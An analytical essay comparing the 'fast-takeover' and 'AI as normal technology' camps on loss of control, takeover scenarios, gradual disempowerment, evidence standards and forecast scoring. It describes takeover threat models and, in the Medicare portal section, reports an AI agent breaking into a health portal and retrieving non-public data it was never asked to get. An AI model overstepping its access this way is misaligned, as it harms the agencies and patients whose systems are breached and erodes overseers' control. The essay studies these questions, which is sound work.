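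Each camp's idea of control depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become relative to people and their tools. The two sides explain this difference in their joint statement in Asterisk. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that it shouldn't be the last or only line of defence, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect methods other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping.

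Even a complete solution to alignment might not guarantee control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, point out that an AI system with no bad goals could still malfunction, as a well-meaning pilot can still crash. They think society will probably give AI enough access and authority for such a malfunction to be catastrophic. For now, they recommend restricting where companies deploy AI, what it can access and what it has permission to do. These measures are similar to those Narayanan and Kapoor favour, although the future Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues expect is closer to the fast-takeover camp's.

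### The two arrows

Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram has one arrow from AI capability to power and another from power to loss of human control. They would intervene at the first arrow, by keeping capable systems away from power. They say that people with the superintelligence view are pessimistic about this and therefore work on the second arrow, through alignment.

The diagram is useful because it places both camps on one picture, but it gives no reason to prefer one arrow over the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that very capable AI gains enough power to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that AI with that much power would use it against people. The chance of both is 2%. Halving either number reduces the combined chance to 1%, so the choice depends on which number people can bring down. The fast-takeover camp thinks competition between companies, and between the United States and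 China, will push the first number close to 100% whatever anyone recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a long record of regulators and firms keeping unproven technology out of consequential jobs.

The two steps affect each other, which the diagram doesn't show. If the AI systems that would act against people are also the ones most inclined to seek power, their chance of gaining it might be 60% instead of 20%, and the chance of catastrophe in the example would be 6%. People may also hand power to a system because it seems trustworthy. Alignment therefore affects the first arrow as well as the second.

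The contrast is also too sharp because neither side rejects the other's approach. Everyone who signed the Asterisk statement, including three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says that people should limit the power of AI systems so that a misaligned one couldn't cause a catastrophe, which is a first-arrow measure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they aren't against alignment and that it has made language models less harmful. The two camps work on different arrows mainly when they think about AI more capable than any that exists today.

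### When people have lost control

"Loss of control" is now a term in law and official reports, but its definitions differ considerably. The most widely cited is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February. They count only scenarios in which general-purpose AI has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. This would require AI that can undermine human control and tends to use that ability. They find early signs of these abilities in current systems, but not at the level needed, and report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

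The previous edition's definition ended slightly differently. In the 2025 wording, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, the AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The change would matter if, for example, people could stop an AI system only by switching off every large data centre in a country for a month. This arguably wouldn't be loss of control under the 2025 wording, because the path is clear, but it would be under the 2026 wording, because the path is "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", since responders can still do something about the first. It also notes that a permanent loss of control wouldn't always lead to extinction.

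Other definitions include much less serious events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single company could lose that ability for an afternoon. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200.

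Stix and colleagues compared many definitions of "loss of control" and found no consensus. In other industries, they found, the term often means something modest. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and the pilot may well bring it back. They suggest three grades for AI. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The normal-technology camp can say that loss of control happens all the time and the fast-takeover camp can say that it has never happened, and both can be right because they can be referring to different grades.

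Bengio and colleagues' definition also requires the AI to be outside "anyone's" control, so it excludes a case where a dictator uses AI to rule the world, because the dictator would still control the AI. People can control every AI system and still lose control of events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control of AI systems from the ability to influence the world in the ways people want, and argues that people can lose that ability through disruption alone, without AI gaining anything.

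The "Flash Crash" of May 2010 is a small example of people lacking control without a takeover. American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Each firm could have turned off its own program, but nobody controlled the prices, and no program had taken over the market. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as the right kind of response to new risks.

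### Four things people call a takeover

The most familiar takeover story is the race ending of *AI 2027*. Readers tend to remember the bioweapon, but people had already agreed to hand over most of the power before the attack. If "takeover" means the attack, it takes a few hours, but if it means the point after which people could no longer have stopped the AI, it happened earlier, on a day that seemed ordinary, when most officials were pleased with their new advisers. The scenario is less sudden than its reputation suggests, and the part before the attack would look to Narayanan and Kapoor like very careless diffusion.

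The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. Decisive risk involves an overt takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. Accumulative risk is "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats", a phrase that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. These threats include severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures. They weaken society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down, and nobody has to end up in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own priorities roughly match the accumulative kind, with two reservations. Kasirzadeh still gives a large role to attackers such as hackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

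Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work and the fighting, and earns the money that governments tax, institutions need people less and can drift away from what people want. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power. Each step can be a sensible decision by a manager or minister who would otherwise fall behind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar process, in which loss of control accumulates "through drift, dependency, and the displacement of human participation".

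Some political scientists make the related argument that a government that lives on oil revenue may listen to its citizens less because it depends less on their taxes. The evidence is disputed, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence in many countries, although they no longer work. So laws and votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least for a time. It is unclear whether they would still do so if the economy needed almost no one.

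In the last version, people lose power to other people. This is a danger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI is aligned and a small committee holds power over humanity's future. Alignment, meaning making AI act as its developers or users intend, can't prevent this and might make it easier, because obedient AI would replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the systemic risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology.

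The last two columns of the table are inferences from the two camps' writings, since neither has published a list of what would count.

| Version | Who ends up with power | Fast-takeover camp | Normal-technology camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | AI systems | The standard case of takeover | A takeover, but a speculative one |
| Accumulative risk | Perhaps nobody | A catastrophe, but not a takeover | A systemic risk |
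| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run institutions, or nobody | A slow takeover, if people can't reverse it | A failure of institutions |
| Concentration of power | A few people | A human takeover with AI's help | A leading danger, but not AI taking over |

People in both camps can understand all four, and they would agree about the first. They would disagree about the third row. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI "as an agent in determining its future", so they would look for the people and organisations responsible. The fast-takeover camp would ask who could stop the process. If nobody could, it would hardly matter to them that no machine had planned it.

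### A firm that follows its AI's advice

In the interview discussed earlier, Narayanan seemed to foresee companies whose chief executives leave most big decisions to AI advisers. Suppose that an AI system at one such company made 100 major recommendations last year, and the chief executive accepted 98. The board can still dismiss the chief executive, the company can cancel its AI contract, and auditors can read the records.

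Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that people are in control, because the adviser has no authority of its own, a human being answers for each decision, and anyone can find out later what went wrong. But they also warn in their essay that a person who has to approve everything may become a rubber stamp. The 98 approvals out of 100 could be a sign of that, or a sign that the advice was good. A better test than the approval rate is whether anyone in the company could recognise bad advice before acting on it. One could check this by mixing in a few recommendations that experts know to be bad and counting how many the chief executive rejects.

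For the fast-takeover camp, whether the company is well run or part of a takeover depends mostly on whether the AI is really trying to serve the company's interests or has hidden goals. The company's offices, accounts and board meetings look the same in both cases. In a footnote to the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say that it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once someone has rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled. They add that nobody is close to showing this.

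The other two slow versions of takeover can't be assessed by looking at one company. If a company has twenty competitors that all follow their AI's advice within minutes, an executive who takes a week to think may lose the market. The executive could still formally reject the advice, but doing so could ruin the firm. If all twenty get their advice from the same developer, that developer may have more influence over the industry than any of its executives do. Kulveit and colleagues would be most interested in the first possibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to worry about the second.

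To judge whether the company is in control, the normal-technology camp looks at authority, responsibility and procedures, which outsiders can mostly check, while the fast-takeover camp looks at the AI system's goals and at what would happen if people tried to overrule it, which nobody can yet check reliably. The two camps could therefore agree on every visible fact about the company and still disagree about whether the company is in control.

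### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

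OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody there read it until the next afternoon. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept access.

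Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The official review referred to an "AI-driven cyber incident", a phrase that suits a faulty product, while The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) wrote of a "rogue OpenAI bot", as if describing a disobedient employee.

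By the definitions above, the breach is a deviation for Stix and colleagues and would fall under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It isn't loss of control for Bengio and colleagues, because the run ended and nobody had to struggle to regain control, and it isn't a takeover for either camp.

The normal-technology camp would probably call the incident a security failure with ordinary causes. The portal had a flaw that a human hacker might also have found. OpenAI gave a system with reduced safeguards access to the open internet, which violates the principle of least privilege, and its monitoring didn't catch what followed. Each of these faults has a known remedy. The Australian government's response also fits this view. The government plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and is considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent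 harmful conduct by an AI model. To apply that offence, a court wouldn't have to decide what the agent was trying to do.

The fast-takeover camp would call the agent's break-in a small failure of alignment and of control, because nobody had asked it to break into anything. The agent met an obstacle and found another way, which is a mild version of the second step in the argument that Swoboda and colleagues describe. The camp would worry about what a more capable system with the same habit would do.

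The case is awkward for both sides. It closely resembles an example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in which a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. They write that this "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign", but in this case OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the problem. They also expect systems to prove themselves in low-stakes settings before anyone trusts them with more, but here the harm occurred in such a setting, during an internal run before any customer had used the agent. That weakens their claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, unless they count internal use with internet access as deployment.

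However, the agent showed no sign of wanting power or of hiding its intentions for later. It seems to have been doing the job it was given without regard for the rules. That is evidence of poor alignment, but hardly of the long-term scheming on which the race ending of *AI 2027* depends. People were also slow to find the breach simply because they had billions of runs to look through.

### "Humans must always retain control"

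On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are that developers should tell governments and the public about risks, that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

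Both camps could accept the second and third guardrails, since they already support transparency and independent audits in the Asterisk statement. The first guardrail combines their two ideas of control. "Does what we want" describes alignment, and being able to "step in" is control in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A government can aim for both, but it will have to decide what to do when it has only one.

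The difference matters in deciding whether a company may train a more capable model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which briefed Burnham, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If "always retain control" means that developers must show in advance that they can control a system, the institute's finding implies that they should stop at some point and wait for better methods. If it means that organisations must keep working controls on the AI they use, training can continue, and inspectors should visit hospitals and banks. Omitting the first policy would seem reckless if *AI 2027* is roughly right, while the second is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

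Parts of Burnham's announcement fit each reading. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, which is the fast-takeover camp's main concern. He also ordered a review of government cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that seemed to involve AI tools. In that case the danger came from people using AI, and the remedies are patches, reporting rules and better-protected computers.

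Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than the fast-takeover camp, but the "always" in the slogan suits them better, because they describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Three members of the fast-takeover camp have signed a footnote that allows for handing important decisions to AI one day. They could accept "always" if control means being able to take those decisions back, but not if it means that people go on making them.

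The statement also leaves open which humans should have control. Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future. A government that feared a superintelligence might allow only a few closely supervised companies to build advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such restrictions concentrate power and leave society more fragile, because fewer people can study the technology or use it for defence. They want to make powerful AI more widely available. The fast-takeover camp fears this would give many people systems that can't be controlled. Each policy protects human control in one sense and endangers it in another, so a treaty that only repeated the slogan would let each government choose either policy.

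Officials could write more specific rules without settling the larger argument. They might require a hospital to name a person who can switch off its AI system, and to show once a year that its staff can treat patients for a week without it. The first requirement would satisfy a narrow reading of human control, while the second would test for the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people can still switch a system off but rely on it too much to do so.

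## Do the two sides accept the same evidence?

Two people can agree on what every word means and still disagree about what counts as a good reason to believe a forecast. If the two camps share no standards for judging such reasons, their disagreement is a case of methodological incommensurability, and clarifying definitions would not end it.

### Which question comes first

Recursive self-improvement is the central question for the fast-takeover camp and a side issue for Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider external bottlenecks decisive. The two camps therefore draw different conclusions from the same news. Interest in the normal-technology essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they might not have understood the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor had never predicted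 that capabilities would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would have counted for or against their thesis. Both events would matter to the fast-takeover camp, because they affect estimates of when AI will automate AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor understand the question about self-improvement and offer an answer, whereas Newton's followers dismissed the question of what causes gravity. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that the output of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that ideas improve at the same rate. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that researchers may be following the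 crowd again.

The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could slow anything else. It also accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that automation will increase gradually, with no single moment when AI starts to improve itself. Its own growth curves are steep but have no jumps, so the two sides disagree about how steep the curve is.

One recent figure could support either side. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, although AI can't yet build its own successor without people. Suppose this means that AI makes writing code eight times faster. If writing code used to take half the time in a research project, and nothing else changes, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster. If it used to take 90% of the time, the project goes about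 4.7 times faster. The normal-technology camp expects the remaining work to stay slow, while the fast-takeover camp expects AI to take that over too. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast take-off. All three could accept measurements of how long whole research projects take as evidence.

### Trends and precedents

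The fast-takeover camp extrapolates trends in AI progress and writes scenarios with specific dates. The normal-technology camp compares AI to earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, and expects similar delays.

Both sides have used self-driving cars as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of bad drivers on the road to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in other jobs where mistakes do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the long delay to the amount of data current AI needs, and thinks future AI may need much less. If an AI system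 learned a dangerous job from twenty hours of practice, this would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, and they would easily understand why.

The AI Futures Project explains the contrast in methods using a 3 March 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" knew that the world usually doesn't change very quickly, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are making the base-raters' mistake. But we can't judge how often a method works from one success, and the AI Futures Project itself cites the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a scare that came to nothing.

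Another problem with extrapolation is that very different curves can look the same at first. Suppose two quantities start at 1. One doubles every year, while the other follows an S-shaped curve, growing at almost the same rate at first but levelling off at 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31, and nobody could tell them apart with ordinary data. After ten years they are at 1,024 and about 506.

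*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces a long dispute of this kind between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that technology as a whole grows exponentially, while Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Both methods have produced embarrassing forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, working from figures for coal, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

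Fisher and Severini conclude that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly for philosophical reasons, and only secondarily for technical ones. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and trace the dispute to three questions:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
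- Will innovations come faster and faster, or will bottlenecks keep pace with them?

They say the answers "are not liable to scientific proof". They use Kuhn's vocabulary, calling the study of technology over very long periods "pre-paradigmatic in a Kuhnian sense" and its methods partly "incommensurate" with those of social scientists who study shorter periods.

They wrote this in January 2025, before either camp's main text came out, and it only partly fits the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, so the first question hardly divides them from the other side. The second does, because they see no use in looking as far ahead. The third question looks at least partly empirical. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, and a count of internet users was enough to show that Modis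 was wrong. A person's philosophy of history may well influence which curve they draw, but data can still refute a curve that covers only the next few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the other side's method some credit. They describe the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* as "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. That is some reason to trust trends and scenarios more for capabilities than for social change, but it doesn't show whether historical precedents would have done any better.

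### What a high score is evidence of

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing AI systems. It saturates when AI does at least as well as human experts on all of it. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both sides wrote that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These benchmarks include difficult exam questions and tasks in which AI fixes problems in real software. Since both sides accept that this could happen, high scores alone can't favour either.

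The two sides disagree about how much construct validity the benchmarks have. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. The exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. But a lawyer's job includes writing court filings, where there is no single correct answer and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession.

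Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is important, but think it is smaller than the other side does. They regard two benchmarks, RE-Bench (problems in machine-learning research) and HCAST (mostly software tasks), as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

Both sides could be right, because a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. An AI researcher spends a lot of time running experiments to improve a number, which is more like a benchmark task than anything most lawyers do. RE-Bench could be fairly good evidence about AI research and poor evidence about the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that researchers also have to choose which ideas are worth pursuing, and that no benchmark tests this well. They also compare AI with people who use AI, so they could still be right even if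 a system outscored the best unaided expert.

Both sides can complain about the history of benchmarks. For decades researchers treated the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, as the field's great goal. Language models can arguably pass it now, but they are less useful than people had expected such a machine to be. Narayanan and Kapoor compare researchers to mountaineers who keep reaching false summits, and say that this is why critics seem to move the goalposts. The fast-takeover camp can fairly ask them what result would be enough to convince them.

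Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is to build the application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. They recently endorsed a second kind of evidence. In a May 2026 piece in *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google hadn't defined what it counted as human intervention, reported no check on whether the agents had copied existing code, and hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs.

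The five writers still accepted that the result adds to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more "open-world evaluations", in which an AI system attempts one long, realistic task and the researchers report in detail what it did. A careful member of the fast-takeover camp could agree with all their complaints about Google, so the two sides seem to have much the same standards for this kind of evidence.

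### An asteroid and a nuclear war

People in the fast-takeover camp often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and use the estimate to argue for policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no proper basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from an exact model of the deck. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

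Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between epistemic and stochastic uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, whether it would hit was already determined. The uncertainty was epistemic because it came only from the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements resolved it. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is stochastic. It comes from how events will unfold, and more observations now probably won't remove it.

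Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and could perhaps find out. The asteroid was a speculative risk, unlike nuclear war. They classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative because it depends on assumptions about how AI systems will behave, and research could show whether those assumptions hold.

The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would also give nuclear war a probability of 0% or 100%. Unknown facts, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the forecast a great deal. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The Project concedes that the AI case is harder, but considers this a difference of degree.

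The distinction between speculative risks and other risks is coherent, even though it is a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI would develop dangerous goals, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it would. The overall risk is 2%. Research that settled the first question would change this to either 0% or 10%, and it's hard to think of a study that could change the estimate for nuclear war as much. Research on speculative risks can therefore be especially valuable. But until someone has done it, the best estimate is still 2%, which is as good a reason for precautions as any other 2% risk. Astronomers took the asteroid YR4 seriously and kept measuring it, even though its true risk might have been zero.

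The AI Futures Project's second objection is that policymakers shouldn't neglect speculative risks even if the category makes sense. It admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommended neglecting them. They recommend more research on risks, along with defences that would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. They object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In another post from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a restriction needs a stronger justification when the harm is anticipated rather than demonstrated. The AI Futures Project thinks that waiting for proof means treating deep uncertainty as safety.

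So the camps place the burden of proof differently, and this would matter even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose restricting AI would prevent a catastrophe that does 50 units of harm, and an unnecessary restriction does 1 unit. Comparing expected harms, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2%. If an unnecessary restriction does 10 units of harm, perhaps because it concentrates power in a few companies, the chance has to be above about 17%. Two people who both believe the chance is 5% could then accept all the same evidence and recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how harmful an unnecessary restriction would be.

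### Two outlooks among AI experts

A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, bears on whether people other than a few well-known writers divide in this way. Field emailed it to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and reported how well they knew eight technical concepts.

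Field found that beliefs tended to cluster into two outlooks. People with the "controllable tool" outlook thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook thought that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

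The groups are less separate than their names suggest. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Field assigns these statements to opposite outlooks, but if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Field identified the outlooks from correlations between answers, and these can exist even if most people hold mixed views.

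Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency to seek things like resources and survival whatever the final goal. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing this concept and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowing it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. In addition, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme.

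Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, including a vivid argument that AGI is near and an ordinary news article as a control. None of the texts clearly changed people's opinions. Field thinks this supports the idea that people hold robust worldviews, though few people would change their minds on any subject after reading for five minutes.

### Where podcast guests part ways

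*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines people's reasons rather than their opinions. It first came out in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. The study used language models to break the guests' arguments about AI into five types of premise: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two models did each task independently, and a third combined their results.

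They studied existential risk by pairing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as reaching conflicting conclusions. They then looked for the root disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement first. The table compares each premise type's share of the root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other four.

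| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

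In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements were over values, because speakers disputed whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. That debate was much smaller, and although the share was higher than expected, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that the method can detect moral disagreement where it exists.

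For existential risk, the results count against the idea that the two sides mainly want different things, but they are weaker evidence that the sides share a language. Koçak and colleagues define a disagreement as two incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two speakers used "control" in such different senses that their claims were about different propositions, the method would tend to miss the problem or record a disagreement that wasn't there. The models also had to fill in unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions, and speakers left about 40% of definitions unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

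Few of the guests belong to either camp in the narrow sense, and most never debated each other. Still, only a small share of the disagreements were about present facts. This is consistent with the dispute about diffusion, where both camps could accept the same surveys but disagreed about what the surveys implied.

### Kuhn's five values

Neither camp rejects any of Kuhn's five values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Both care about accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, praised Kokotajlo's technical forecasts even though they distrust the method that produced them. Each camp also accuses the other of inconsistency, which would be pointless unless both valued consistency.

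But the two sides weigh Kuhn's values differently. His idea of consistency includes fitting with other accepted theories, and by this measure the normal-technology camp does better. It relies on economic history, and its expectations about jobs are within the range of economists' forecasts, though towards the more dramatic end. The fast-takeover camp is more willing to break with that history, because it thinks AI that can do research is a new kind of technology. Its theory has greater scope over time, since it covers what happens after AI surpasses people, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too far ahead to predict usefully. Both sides can claim simplicity, one by assuming that a trend will continue and the other by assuming that AI will behave like other technologies.

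On these values, the two camps seem to be like Kuhn's competent scientists, who share standards and still reach different verdicts. The standard they most likely don't share is that a good theory should provide a scenario with dates. The fast-takeover camp expects this, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scenarios meaningful only within that camp's worldview.

Even on scenarios, the two sides are closer than they sound. Part II of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is itself a scenario, though an undated one, in which AI is far more advanced and much of people's work consists of supervising machines. A dated scenario can be useful even if it isn't meant to predict every event in it, because having to say what happens each month helps the writer notice steps that don't follow. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept *AI 2027* as that kind of exercise and still refuse to write one for 2045.

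## Can the two sides' predictions be scored against each other?

To score two people's forecasts against each other, a judge needs a single question, a date, a probability from each person, and resolution criteria that both accept, meaning a rule fixed in advance for which observations make the forecast true or false. Public predictions about AI seldom come with all of these. For example, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write a more precise version of that prediction before giving it a probability of about 6%. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also said what it expected to happen before then.

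### One forecast, two criteria

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.3 chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 0 to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.3.

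Suppose two forecasters are asked whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The one from the fast-takeover camp gives a probability of 0.5, and the one from the normal-technology camp gives 0.02 (both figures are invented). When the date comes, a company has a system that matches top experts in every laboratory test, but people still do most jobs.

| Criterion for "AGI" | Outcome | Score for 0.5 | Score for 0.02 |
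|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do in a laboratory | Yes | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Which jobs AI actually does | No | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

The normal-technology forecaster loses badly on the first criterion and wins easily on the second, although the two forecasters agree about every fact.

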